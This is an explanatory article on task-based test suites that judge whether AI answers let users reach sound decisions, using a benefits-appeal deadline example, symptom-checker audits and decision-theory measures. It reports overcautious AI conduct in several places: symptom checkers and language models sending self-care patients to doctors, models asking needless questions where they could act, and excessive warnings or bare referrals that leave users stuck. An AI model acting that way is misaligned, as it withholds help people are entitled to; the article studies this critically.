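# Task-based test suites: judging whether AI answers let users reach a decision

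## Tests built on questions and tests built on tasks

A task-based test suite is a fixed set of written situations for testing an AI system. In each one, a person has a decision to make, such as whether to call an ambulance for chest pain or whether to appeal against a refused benefit claim, and asks the system for help. People qualified in the subject decide beforehand what the person should do. The system passes if its reply would lead the person to do it.

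Most published tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are question-answer benchmarks. Their makers collect questions with known answers, put them to the model and count how many it gets right. MMLU and GPQA, two of the best known, consist of exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems with short answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report the scores as if they were the same thing as ability, so a model that does well on mathematics problems counts as one that can reason mathematically.

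A high score of that sort doesn't show whether a person could act on what the model tells them. Task-based suites are meant to test this. A suite is made up of scenarios, each with six parts. The user is the person asking, with whatever they can be expected to know. The facts are what the user tells the system, including some that are irrelevant. The decision is what the user has to settle, and the options are the choices open to them. The expected outcome is the option, or set of acceptable options, that a good reply should lead to. Domain experts (doctors, lawyers or benefits officers, depending on the subject) set it before anyone runs the test. The pass mark is the rule that turns an expert's findings about a reply into a pass or a fail.

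### One rule, tested twice

Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to file an appeal within 30 days of the date on the refusal letter but lets them send evidence later. The office publishes this rule in its guidance, so a model's training data may well include it. An evaluator could test the model on the rule with either a question or a task.

| Part | Question form | Task form |
|---|---|---|
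| User | Nobody in particular | A claimant without legal training |
| Facts | None | The letter has the date 3 March and arrived on 14 March. Today is 1 April. New evidence is due on 10 April. |
| Decision | None; the question is how long a claimant has to appeal | When to file, and whether to wait for the evidence |
| Options | Any length of time | File now, wait and file everything together, or give up |
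| Expected outcome | 30 days from the date on the letter | File by 2 April and send the evidence afterwards |
| Pass mark | The reply matches the key | The reply tells the user to file by 2 April and makes clear that the evidence can follow |

Thirty days from 3 March run out on 2 April, which for this user is tomorrow.

A system that correctly answers the question, giving the deadline as 30 days from the date on the letter, can still get the scenario wrong. It may count from 14 March, the day the user learned of the refusal, and arrive at 13 April. Because the evidence is due three days before that date, the system advises the user to wait and send everything together. The user then sends the appeal on 10 April, eight days late. Or the system may repeat the rule correctly, add that good evidence strengthens an appeal, and recommend a complete file. Every sentence of that reply could be true,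 but a user who follows it misses the deadline. Another reply might give the 2 April deadline without mentioning the evidence. It would fail under the pass mark in the table, because a user who believes that an appeal needs its evidence attached may wait for the evidence.

The scenario catches the first mistake because the evidence is expected to arrive after the true deadline but before the false one. A system that gets the starting date wrong will therefore also give the wrong advice about what to do. If the user already had the evidence, nearly any system would tell them to send it in, and the scenario would hardly distinguish careful systems from careless ones.

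A system that doesn't know the rule can still pass the task test if it tells everyone with a refusal letter to appeal the same day and send any evidence later. To tell competence from caution, the test writer would need a second scenario in which appealing immediately does harm. A fail also doesn't show whether the system went wrong on the rule, the starting date, the calculation, or the choice between filing and waiting. A question test shows clearly whether the system knows the rule. This is a good reason to run both tests, since a system that fails only the task evidently knows the rule but doesn't apply it.

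### Where task-based testing comes from

Task-based testing began in usability work, before language models existed. Usability specialists judge a product by whether its users accomplish what they came to do. The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998) made effectiveness a component of usability and defined it as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". A goal is an intended outcome, and a task is the activity needed to reach it. The standard warns evaluators against describing tasks solely by the product's features. Buyers can also use it to set acceptance criteria before development begins, much as test suite writers now fix the expected outcome before testing.

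*Customized Common Industry Format Template for Electronic Health Record Usability Testing* (Schumacher and Lowry, 2010), a document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how to run a task-based test. Clinicians use an electronic health record to complete tasks such as finding the results of recent blood work. An administrator times them and may not explain how to use the software. The first measure listed is the number of tasks the clinicians complete in the allotted time without assistance. Schumacher and Lowry recommend tasks that are frequent, critical or likely to give users trouble. They say the results can serve as a baseline for later versions and rival products if the tasks stay the same.

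Research on search systems had something close to a question-answer tradition. Its dominant method, the Cranfield model of the 1960s, uses a collection of documents, a set of queries and judgments about which documents are relevant, so no searcher need take part. Borlund and Ingwersen (1997), in *The development of a method for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems*, gave real users what they called a simulated work task situation. Borlund (2003), in *The IIR evaluation model*, describes this as a short "cover story" that gives the test person a reason to search. In one story, the person will soon graduate, plans to look for a job in industry, and wants to know how employment is developing and what qualifications employers will want. Each person devises their own searches from the story and judges the documents by whether they help with the situation, whatever the wording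 of the query. Everyone gets the same story, so the results remain comparable. Borlund also checked whether people treat these assigned needs as they treat their own, and statistical tests showed no difference. However, the stories had to suit the group, and the one that worked best was one the test persons could relate to.

The closest forerunner of today's suites is *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), an audit of 23 free symptom checkers published in the medical journal *BMJ*. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and return possible diagnoses or advice on how urgently to seek care. None of those tested was a language model like today's. A researcher entered 45 vignettes, short descriptions of a patient, divided equally among emergencies, cases for ordinary care and cases for self care. Two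 physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026).

The checkers gave the appropriate advice on urgency in 57% of evaluations. They did so in 80% of emergencies, 55% of ordinary cases and only 33% of self-care cases, so they leaned towards sending people to a doctor unnecessarily. The breakdown is more informative than the total. With three equal groups, a checker that sent every patient to the emergency department would get every emergency right but score 33% overall, the same as the worst checker in the audit.

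In the usability laboratory, clinicians using the health record and graduates using the search engine did the tasks themselves, so evaluators could see whether they succeeded. The 2015 audit scored the advice without involving anyone who had symptoms or a decision to make. Critics have since objected that this assumes advice leads directly to action. Kopka and Feufel hold that vignette studies can establish only "technical accuracy", and that studies with users are needed to find out whether laypeople decide better with the tool than without it. The objection applies fully to a task-based suite for AI systems, because it has the same design as the audit.

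### The case for question benchmarks

Question benchmarks have large advantages, though they look crude by comparison. Most are public, so anyone can rerun them and check a published result. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, their clear metrics show policymakers how well models perform and researchers which problems remain unsolved. They are also cheap. In *Long-Form Tasks*, an account of test methods at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates advanced models), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe the cost as a fixed investment and a short period of expert work. After that, each new model costs little to test.

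Software can score far more replies than any panel of experts could. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each of 56 benchmarks and used software to score all the replies, as many as three million.

Larger test suites give more precise scores. The best symptom checker in the 2015 audit got 78% of its triage advice right, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 91%. With 1,000 items, the same score would have an interval of about two and a half points either way. A few dozen scenarios are therefore enough to distinguish a good system from a bad one, but ranking two good ones is difficult with so few. Kopka and Feufel nevertheless recommend a minimum of 45 vignettes, because a single evaluator can prepare and enter that many in a reasonable time.

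Tests built on questions are quick to score because there is so little to read. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which software checks whether the reply is the same as the key. Only 13.0% used human ratings at all. The reply in the appeal scenario is a paragraph of prose, so a domain expert or a second language model (a model judge) has to read it and decide whether the claimant would know to file tomorrow. Either one's judgment can be disputed in a way that a match with "30 days" cannot. Replies to tasks can also be long. Pencharz and colleagues ask models for complete laboratory plans, for instance to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide, and expect a good plan to exceed 3,000 tokens (word fragments), against about 300 for the answer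 to an ordinary question. A human expert would need several hours for the plan and a few minutes for the question.

The answer key for a question often already exists. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and a single line of official guidance is enough for the appeal question. But experts have to write the key for a task. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) assembled 11 kinds of professional work in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, including summaries of legal cases and clinical notes, and experts spent more than 10 hours on the marking guide for the legal summaries alone. Even then, a guide may leave out good answers, a problem that does not arise when a question has one right answer. Pencharz and colleagues note that a reply gets a low mark if it takes a sound approach the experts did not foresee.

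### The case against them

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test result supports claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their makers said they did. A mismatch between a score and the ability it is taken to show can go unnoticed, as in the review's example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score does not predict how well a model will perform with larger numbers.

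The gap is wider for help with decisions. Pencharz and colleagues accept that short questions effectively measure what a model knows. But they object that experts invent the questions without drawing on conversations with users, so it is unclear whether a user would ever need the fact or whether having it would get them past the point where they were stuck. For example, the claimant's letter may already state the time limit, but the claimant still needs to realize that they must not let the evidence delay the filing.

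Older results on professional work support the same conclusion. Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since overtaken. The models produced something for over 67% of the points that the experts required. But when a model judge compared the content with a human reference, the best model scored only 26.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both omissions and unsupported additions. The outputs looked like expert work, but much of their content was wrong, which is dangerous for a reader who cannot check it.

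Choosing a reasoning benchmark over a knowledge benchmark may not solve the problem, even if the appeal scenario calls for reasoning. Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks rank the same models. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities and the benchmarks captured them, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not. In an analysis of individual items, a single underlying ability also predicted the models' answers about as well as two separate ones. Desai and colleagues concede that some general ability may raise scores on every benchmark and obscure real differences, so the finding does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. It does show that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what a high score predicts.

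The same study examined whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with a model judge). Both had an effect, but the coefficient for format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used a model judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. Many task-based suites depend on a model judge, so if two of them agree on which system is best, part of the agreement may come from the way they are scored. The study left out benchmarks that need human scoring or more than one exchange, so it provides no evidence on suites that experts mark by hand.

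Tests built on questions are easier to repeat than tests built on tasks, but by less than one would expect. In principle, the evaluator sends the same text and applies the same answer key each time. But when Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, the correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that scored free-text answers by exact matching, and 0.74 on the other ten. They attributed the discrepancy to differences in prompting that changed the format of the answers. The figures are rough because the two studies had only three models in common, but they show how easily a correct answer in the wrong format can distort a score.

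Scenarios can also be reused, though they may need more detail for newer tools. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a five-year follow-up, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) used the 45 vignettes from 2015 and kept the original correct answers. Some apps asked about things the vignettes didn't mention, such as when the complaint began or how bad the pain was, so two physicians on the team supplied the missing details.

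The last difference is exposure to training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it public, which can include a published benchmark and its answer key. Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They note that models did significantly worse on new problems resembling those in GSM8K, and advise leaving some items unpublished. Contamination does little harm when a question tests a bare fact, since a system that has memorised the time limit does know it, but it weakens any larger claim based on the score.

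Scenarios leak as well, and the vignettes of 2015 have had years to do so, but scenarios are easier to renew. If the date on the refusal letter is changed to 10 March, the deadline becomes 9 April, and an answer of "file by 2 April" shows that the system has memorised the old version. The question form can't be renewed this way because the time limit is always 30 days. Some changes to a scenario require the writer to consult the experts again. With a letter dated 12 March, the deadline falls on 11 April, one day after the evidence is due, and somebody qualified has to decide whether waiting for the evidence is now acceptable or reckless.

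## What it means for an answer to let a user decide

The claimant in the appeal scenario only needs a reply to give the date 2 April and say that the evidence can be sent later. When judging whether a reply gives a user what they need, it helps to separate five properties that people often confuse. An answer is true if its statements match the facts, and relevant if it bears on which option is best. It is complete if it leaves out nothing of substance on the subject. It is actionable if it names a step the user can take. It is sufficient if this particular user, given what they already know and can do, would choose well after reading it. The table applies these properties to some replies the claimant might get, using the office's full guidance on appeals as the standard of completeness.

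| Reply | True | Relevant | Complete | Actionable | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thousands of people appeal every year." | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "You have 30 days." | Yes | Yes | No | Barely | For a few users |
| "File by 13 April." | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The whole guidance, pasted in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the user finds the rule and applies it |
| "File by 2 April. The evidence can follow." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

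The last reply leaves out the form, the hearing and the chances of success, but the claimant doesn't need them until after they have submitted the appeal.

Linguists faced the same problem in defining what counts as answering a question. One influential theory holds that a question such as "Who is sick?" calls for the full list of sick people. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, objects that someone asking where to buy an Italian newspaper needs only one shop, and someone asking the way to the station needs only one route. The detail required also varies with the situation. In an example van Rooy takes from earlier work, a woman who can say only that she is in Helsinki knows where she is if she is stepping off a plane, but not if she is stepping out of a taxi.

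### Reaching a decision and reaching a good one

The answer "File by 13 April" ends the claimant's indecision at once, so a test that only counted how many users reached a decision would pass it.

Definitions of actionability usually include a word like "informed" to exclude such cases. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls a language model's explanation of its own output actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and take concrete actions. The paper cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the output was wrong, so a user's confidence after reading a reply is poor evidence that the reply was good.

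*Measuring What Matters: A Quality Rubric for Legal AI Answers*, Margaret Hagan's summary of a 2024 conference paper, concludes that a misleading mixture of truth and error is more dangerous than an answer that is wrong throughout, because the mixture sounds authoritative. Hagan, who directs Stanford's Legal Design Lab, had 46 members of the public try AI tools for legal help and asked 21 legal professionals to rank what matters in an answer. The most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as filing deadlines and the names of courts.

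Even an answer with no errors can lead to a bad decision. In many American states, a tenant may withhold rent if the landlord fails to make necessary repairs. That answer is true, relevant and actionable, but a tenant who is told only this may lose their home by acting on it. Many landlords respond by filing for eviction, and tenants who miss a procedural step often lose in court. Hagan wants the answer to include that risk and to direct the tenant to a tenants' rights organisation first.

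### The value of an answer

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a measure that covers all these cases. The value of an answer is the expected payoff of the choice the user makes after reading it, minus the expected payoff of the choice they would have made without it. An expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

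In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 claimants are in the same position as the one in the scenario. Filing on time is worth 750 to each of them, allowing for the chance that the appeal fails. Filing late wastes effort worth 50.

| What the claimants read | File on time | File late | Mean payoff | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 190 | |
| "You have 30 days" | 35 | 65 | 230 | 40 |
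| "File by 2 April" | 95 | 5 | 710 | 520 |
| "File by 13 April" | 10 | 90 | 30 | −160 |

With no answer, 30 claimants gain 750 and 70 lose 50, a net gain of 19,000, or 190 each. One true answer raises this mean by 40 and the other by 520, thirteen times as much. The false answer leaves claimants worse off than no answer. No answer could raise the mean by more than 560, which would require all 100 claimants to file on time. Perhaps the five who are still late after reading "file by 2 April" are waiting for their evidence, which that answer doesn't mention.

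Every claimant who moves from late to on time gains 800, so the order of the answers depends only on how many claimants each one moves. A test writer can therefore rank answers to a single scenario with one good and one bad result without putting a figure on the payoffs. The figures matter when there are more than two possible results, or when someone averages over scenarios and has to decide how many missed discounts equal one missed emergency.

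Van Rooy took the measure from Bayesian statistics and applied it to conversation, using a small example. A person has three possible actions and thinks three states of the world equally likely. The first action yields 4, 1 and 1 in the three states, the second −2, 7 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 4. The second has the best average, 3, so the person would choose it. If they learn that the first state holds, they switch to the first action and get 4 instead of −2, so the information is worth 6. If they learn only that the first state does not hold, they still don't know which of the other two does, but no action beats the second in either. In van Rooy's terms, this incomplete answer resolves the decision problem.

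It is also worth nothing by the measure above, because the person would have chosen the second action anyway. Van Rooy finds this too strict, since information that confirms a choice seems useful, and proposes comparing what the person can expect after learning the fact with what they could expect before. Under that proposal, the second piece of information is worth 2.5. But bad news can then have a negative value, which is a drawback for testing AI systems. A claimant who learns that the deadline is tomorrow has worse prospects than they thought, and a test shouldn't mark a reply down for telling them.

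Most of the literature calculates value for an ideal reader. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a reader who knows all the relevant probabilities, updates them correctly and picks the best option. In its example, the loss is 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 100 for getting caught in the rain without one, so the reader should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. A forecast that raises the chance from 50% to 90% is informative but worthless to this reader, who would have taken the umbrella anyway.

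An ideal claimant who read "you have 30 days" and was unsure whether to count from the date on the letter or from its arrival would file by the earlier date to be safe, provided they knew they could send evidence later. The two true answers are worth the same to that claimant, so the whole gap between 40 and 520 comes from what real people fail to do with a general rule. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise distinguishes the value of an AI's output to someone who uses it optimally from its value to people who may misread it or give it the wrong weight. It takes a rising score on a fixed benchmark as evidence that the output is worth more on its own, but in assistance, the value that counts is that of the output combined with what the human already knows.

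Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, come closer to real use by modelling a person who reads a long answer, forms probabilities from it and then acts, for instance by choosing a patient's treatment. Ideally, they would train a language model directly to reduce the loss from that choice. As a proxy, they train and score it on calibration, which means that events readers give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration helps only readers who act sensibly on those probabilities.

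Accurate advice can lead even a rational person to a worse final choice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this for people who can make further checks, with some effort, before they act. In their example, treatment helps a low-risk patient a little and a severely ill patient a lot, but harms a patient with a third condition. Without advice, the doctor is uncertain enough to order tests. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, although they would have improved the decision. This can happen only when there are at least three possible states. Making the advice more informative may at first make the decision worse. The result concerns only the quality of the decision, not the effort saved by skipping tests. The claimant faces a similar risk if a plausible reply stops them from phoning the benefits office.

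### A pension paid by cheque

The Government of Canada has published a real exchange from AI Answers, a service built on GPT-4.1 that it began testing in 2025. The user had direct deposit for income tax refunds but received Old Age Security (OAS), the public pension, by cheque. OAS asked the user to sign up for direct deposit. The user replied that they already had it, but the cheques kept coming.

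The system replied that the tax agency and OAS do not automatically share direct deposit information and that the user had to sign up for OAS direct deposit separately. It referred the user to the government's direct deposit page for instructions and added that the change might take one or two payment cycles.

Official pages support this. According to the Government of Canada's *Direct deposit help centre*, the office that collects bank details shares them within government only with the department that issues the payment. The Government of Canada's *Direct deposit* page has separate instructions for tax payments and for OAS. Enrolling for one payment from the tax agency also covers the agency's other payments, which may be why the user expected it to cover the pension too.

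The system told the user to sign up, as OAS already had, and the instruction was true and actionable both times. It failed the first time because the user believed they had already signed up. The system also explained why that belief was wrong, which let the user see that writing to OAS again would achieve nothing. Guo and colleagues measure the extra payoff that a piece of information makes possible beyond what the person's decisions already reflect. A second reminder from OAS would have scored close to zero on this measure.

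The reply is incomplete because it leaves the steps to a linked page, where the user has to choose between a Canadian and a foreign bank account and needs a My Service Canada Account to enrol online. It is still sufficient for deciding what to do. It may not be sufficient for doing it, depending on how well this pensioner copes with online accounts, and the published exchange ends before the user acts.

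### Hard cases

Suppose a system tells the claimant to file by 2 April because the office closes for a holiday on the 3rd. There is no holiday, but the claimant files on time, so the calculation gives the reply full credit. It would lose credit over a larger group of users, because someone with a letter from mid-February might be told about the same holiday and miss a deadline in March. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, distinguish a statement's value for a listener's beliefs from its value for their actions. Here the reply gives the claimant a false belief but still leads them to file on time. A test writer can mark the reason separately, or change the date on the letter and see whether the advice changes with it.

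Bad luck can also make a good decision look wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that somebody who takes an umbrella because of a forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. The decision should be judged against the best choice given the information available at the time. The expected outcome for a scenario therefore depends on what the claimant could know on 1 April, whatever later happened to the appeal.

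A clarifying question is worth nothing until the user answers it. Suppose the claimant hasn't mentioned the date on the letter. The system can give the general rule, worth 40, or ask for the date and then reply "file by 2 April", worth 520 to each user who answers. If 80 in 100 answer, asking is worth 416 on average. Asking is better than giving the general rule as long as at least 8 in 100 answer. In the Canadian trials, however, some users apparently never scrolled down to the system's questions, and the team added an indicator to show that there was more to read.

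Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this comparison into a rule for language models: ask only if the expected improvement in the final choice exceeds the burden on the user of answering. They tested it with models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the same degree of doubt could justify a question in diagnosis but not in the guessing game. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that asking first may gain nothing if the user can easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. That is plausible for a household assistant that puts the cups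 on the wrong shelf, but the claimant who files on 10 April cannot try again.

A system can give a conditional answer without waiting for more information from the user: "If the letter is dated 3 March, file by 2 April. If the date is later, count 30 days from it." This is sufficient if the user can check the fact in time and tell which branch applies to them. The claimant can do both because they have the letter in hand. A patient who reads "go to hospital if the pain comes from your heart" still has to make the judgment they wanted help with. Many replies fall between these two, and scoring them is a recurring problem in tests of emergency triage.

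A referral to a professional helps only if the user can reach one. If the deadline is tomorrow and the adviser's first free appointment is next week, a claimant who waits to "speak to an adviser" loses the chance to appeal. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) treats an AI that withholds its recommendation as one that recommends whatever the person had already decided, and a bare referral has much the same effect when the user can't reach a professional. Hagan points out that most people who look for legal help online have no access to a lawyer, and found that excessive warnings can discourage them from doing anything at all. Sometimes seeing a professional is the right decision, because nobody could settle the matter from a written description. The reply then has to make clear whom to see, how soon, and what to do in the meantime, as in "File today, then take your evidence to an adviser."

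An ideal reader takes in everything, so the length of an answer makes no difference to them. Hullman and colleagues list two ways in which actual people fall short of this. They may miss something that matters in what they see, or they may take it all in but not work out the best response. A long guide that gives the time limit in its eleventh paragraph makes the first failure more likely, and a reply that says only "you have 30 days" makes the second more likely. Expert graders can easily overlook the first failure because they have to read every reply to the end.

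The hardest case is a choice that depends on the user's values. The figure of 750 belongs to the claimant. If the sum at stake is small and an appeal would mean months of distress, giving up may be a good decision, and no benefits officer can say otherwise from knowledge of the rules. Hullman and colleagues found a version of this problem in research on people who make decisions with AI help. Of 46 recent studies, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those had given participants enough information to work out the best choice, including how the researchers would score the choices. A scenario has the same defect if it has a single expected outcome but doesn't include what the user cares about. The writer can state the user's priorities, accept more than one option, or require the reply to explain what each option would involve.

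### Attempts to measure it

A system can recommend an option without asking about the user's preferences if that option is best whatever the user prefers. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) builds a benchmark on this rule. The model should act if some option is acceptable under every preference or objective that the request leaves open. It should ask if each possibility has a solution but no single option suits them all. If nothing meets the constraints, learning more about preferences can't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the request, along with an action that would then work. For a group looking for an apartment, that change might be a higher budget or a longer commute.

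The tasks cover choosing an apartment, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and stable matching (pairing people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners). The tasks come in pairs that share the same kind of missing information or constraint, but only one task in each pair requires a question or a change. A model that asks whenever information is missing will therefore get one task wrong in each pair with missing information. Software works out the right step and checks the reply, without using a model as a judge.

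GPT-6-Astra chose the right step in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks and got both members right in 85.6% of pairs. It rarely failed to step in when it needed to. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it could simply have acted, as did 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551.

Choosing the right step is only part of a usable reply, so Li and colleagues also checked whether the reply contained a valid action, question or change. On half the tasks, they compared the original prompts with prompts that specified the required contents and format.

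| Model | Right step, original prompt | Fully correct, original prompt | Right step, contents spelled out | Fully correct, contents spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.6% | 50.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 85.7% | 32.2% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.1% | 50.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The low scores under the original prompts reflect the test more than the models. In the full set, GPT-6-Astra recognised all 720 requests that needed a change, yet none of its replies passed, because each lacked an action in the field the software checked, which the original prompts had not consistently specified. A human reader might have found some of those replies usable. The smaller rise in right steps is more interesting, because it means that describing the required reply also changed what the models decided to do.

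The rule is useful in the appeal scenario, where a system may not need to ask for the date on the letter if the claimant leaves it out. "File today and send the evidence later" is right for every date that still leaves time to appeal, and it beats both replies in the calculation above. But the rule requires a question whenever no option suits every case, even if the exception is very unlikely or the difference trivial. Dong and colleagues would instead weigh the benefit of asking against the trouble to the user. The benchmark also has no human reader, so it can't show whether anyone would understand the reply.

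In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, Drammeh (2025) tried to directly score how useful recommendations are to engineers dealing with a failed software service. The score is a weighted sum of validity (whether the actions are technically possible, 40%), specificity (whether they contain details such as commands and version numbers, 30%) and correctness (how many words they share with the known solution, 30%). A recommendation that scores above 0.5 counts as actionable. Drammeh gave TinyLlama, a very small model with about a billion parameters, either one broad prompt or a chain of three narrower ones. The single prompt produced actionable recommendations in 2 of 115 trials, and the chain did so in all 116.

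Those figures come from a single incident, in which the solution was to return the login service to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections. The measure is also weak, because it can distinguish a vague recommendation from a specific one but not a good decision from its opposite. Every recommendation in the study got full marks for validity, so each started at 0.4 and needed little more than another 0.1 to pass. By the published formula, the instruction "do not rollback auth-service to v2.3.0" would score 0.85, above the chained prompts' average of 0.69, because it is possible, contains a version number and shares four of the solution's nine words. Drammeh acknowledges that the score captures surface features and not meaning, and planned to compare it with experts' ratings.

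Stanford's criteria come much closer to what users need, because Hagan's team developed them with legal experts and members of the public. The Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* began with 22 candidate criteria. Among other things, a good answer sets out clear steps, asks for missing facts, applies to the user's jurisdiction and refers the user to services that can help. It must not misstate deadlines or other procedure. Users cared less about legal citations than lawyers tend to assume.

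The list lacks an expected outcome. A reply could give the claimant the correct rule but recommend a complete file. If it used plain language, listed the steps and ended with a free helpline number, it would do well on most of the criteria, even though a claimant who followed it would still file on 10 April.

The criteria also don't show how much an error matters. Hagan prefers a slightly imprecise answer with clear steps to an accurate one without them. Hagan's example tells a tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", and warns that the period may differ. A tenant who has ten days would just respond earlier than necessary, but one who has five could respond too late and lose the case.

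## How scenarios are written

To test whether "often 7 days" is a safe answer for a tenant, the writer must first decide how long that tenant has to respond. Writers of task-based suites make many such choices, and the score depends on those choices as well as on the system being tested.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 413 business decisions set in Europe, released in August. The team screened CVs and interviewed candidates to choose 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management. The experts wrote items from cases they had worked on. Each item has a question of about 200 words and a checklist of five to ten points that a good reply must cover.

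### Choosing the decisions

Kopka and Feufel tell evaluators to define the use case and the users before they collect any vignettes. Earlier evaluators often didn't, and some of their vignettes describe complaints such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which people recognise after the first episode and would rarely look up. *Online Symptom Checkers*, a 2022 paper on evaluation standards, found no guidance on how many vignettes a set needs, which conditions it should cover or how closely it should match the tool's users.

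One approach is to base scenarios on known mistakes. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) has complicated rules for helping low-income American households buy food. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about the Californian version. They took the topics from federal data on errors in real SNAP cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. The questions therefore concentrate on what is difficult, which makes them somewhat less realistic. Caseworkers who answered a selection of them said that only about half reflected their daily work with clients.

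Researchers can also fix the number of cases for each expected outcome. For *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* (2023), five general practitioners wrote set numbers of cases for three gynaecological conditions. Some patients had clear signs of the condition, some had none, and some had signs too unspecific to strongly suggest it. Quotas guarantee enough borderline cases to learn from, but the overall score then depends on the mix of patients the researchers chose.

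Arnal and colleagues let scenario writers choose their own topics, provided that they knew the situation first-hand and could say with certainty what any correct answer must contain. That condition makes answers easier to mark, but it probably also excludes many of the decisions executives most want help with, because experienced people disagree about them. The mix of subjects depends on how much each writer contributed, with 141 product decisions and only 74 in finance.

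### Collecting real cases

An expert who writes up an old case knows how it ended and may include only the facts that turned out to matter. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, avoided this by taking cases from people who were still deciding what to do. They downloaded two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where members of the public ask verified physicians medical questions. After they removed duplicates and posts longer than 1,000 characters, 5,388 remained.

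They then drew posts at random and read 526 of them. They excluded 423, for instance because the writer had already seen a doctor, wanted only general information or quoted laboratory results that most people wouldn't have. They excluded another 58 because they had already filled the quota for that kind of symptom. The quotas, such as five cases of muscle or bone pain and one of chest pain, came from data on what people enter into symptom checkers. The remaining 45 posts became the vignettes.

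The researchers compared results on these posts with those on the 45 vignettes from 2015, which clinicians had adapted from textbooks and other medical sources. The language models, tested in November 2023, were GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2, all long since surpassed by newer ones.

| Correct advice on urgency | Vignettes of 2015 | Patients' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, all cases | 60.9% | 62.4% |
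| Symptom checkers, all cases | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Language models, all cases | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Language models, ordinary care | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Language models, self-care | 18.7% | 6.2% |

The rankings also changed. On a score adjusted for case difficulty, Drugs.com fell from first to seventh among 12 symptom checkers, and Healthwise rose from fifth to first.

The mix of cases in the new set could account for the language models' higher scores, so those scores don't show that the models did better with real patients. The published percentages imply that the new set had two emergencies, 30 cases for ordinary care and 13 for self-care. A system that told every patient to see a doctor within the week would score 67% on that set, almost exactly what the models averaged, but only 33% on the older set, which was split equally among the three categories. The models came close to doing this,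 since they got nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the self-care cases wrong.

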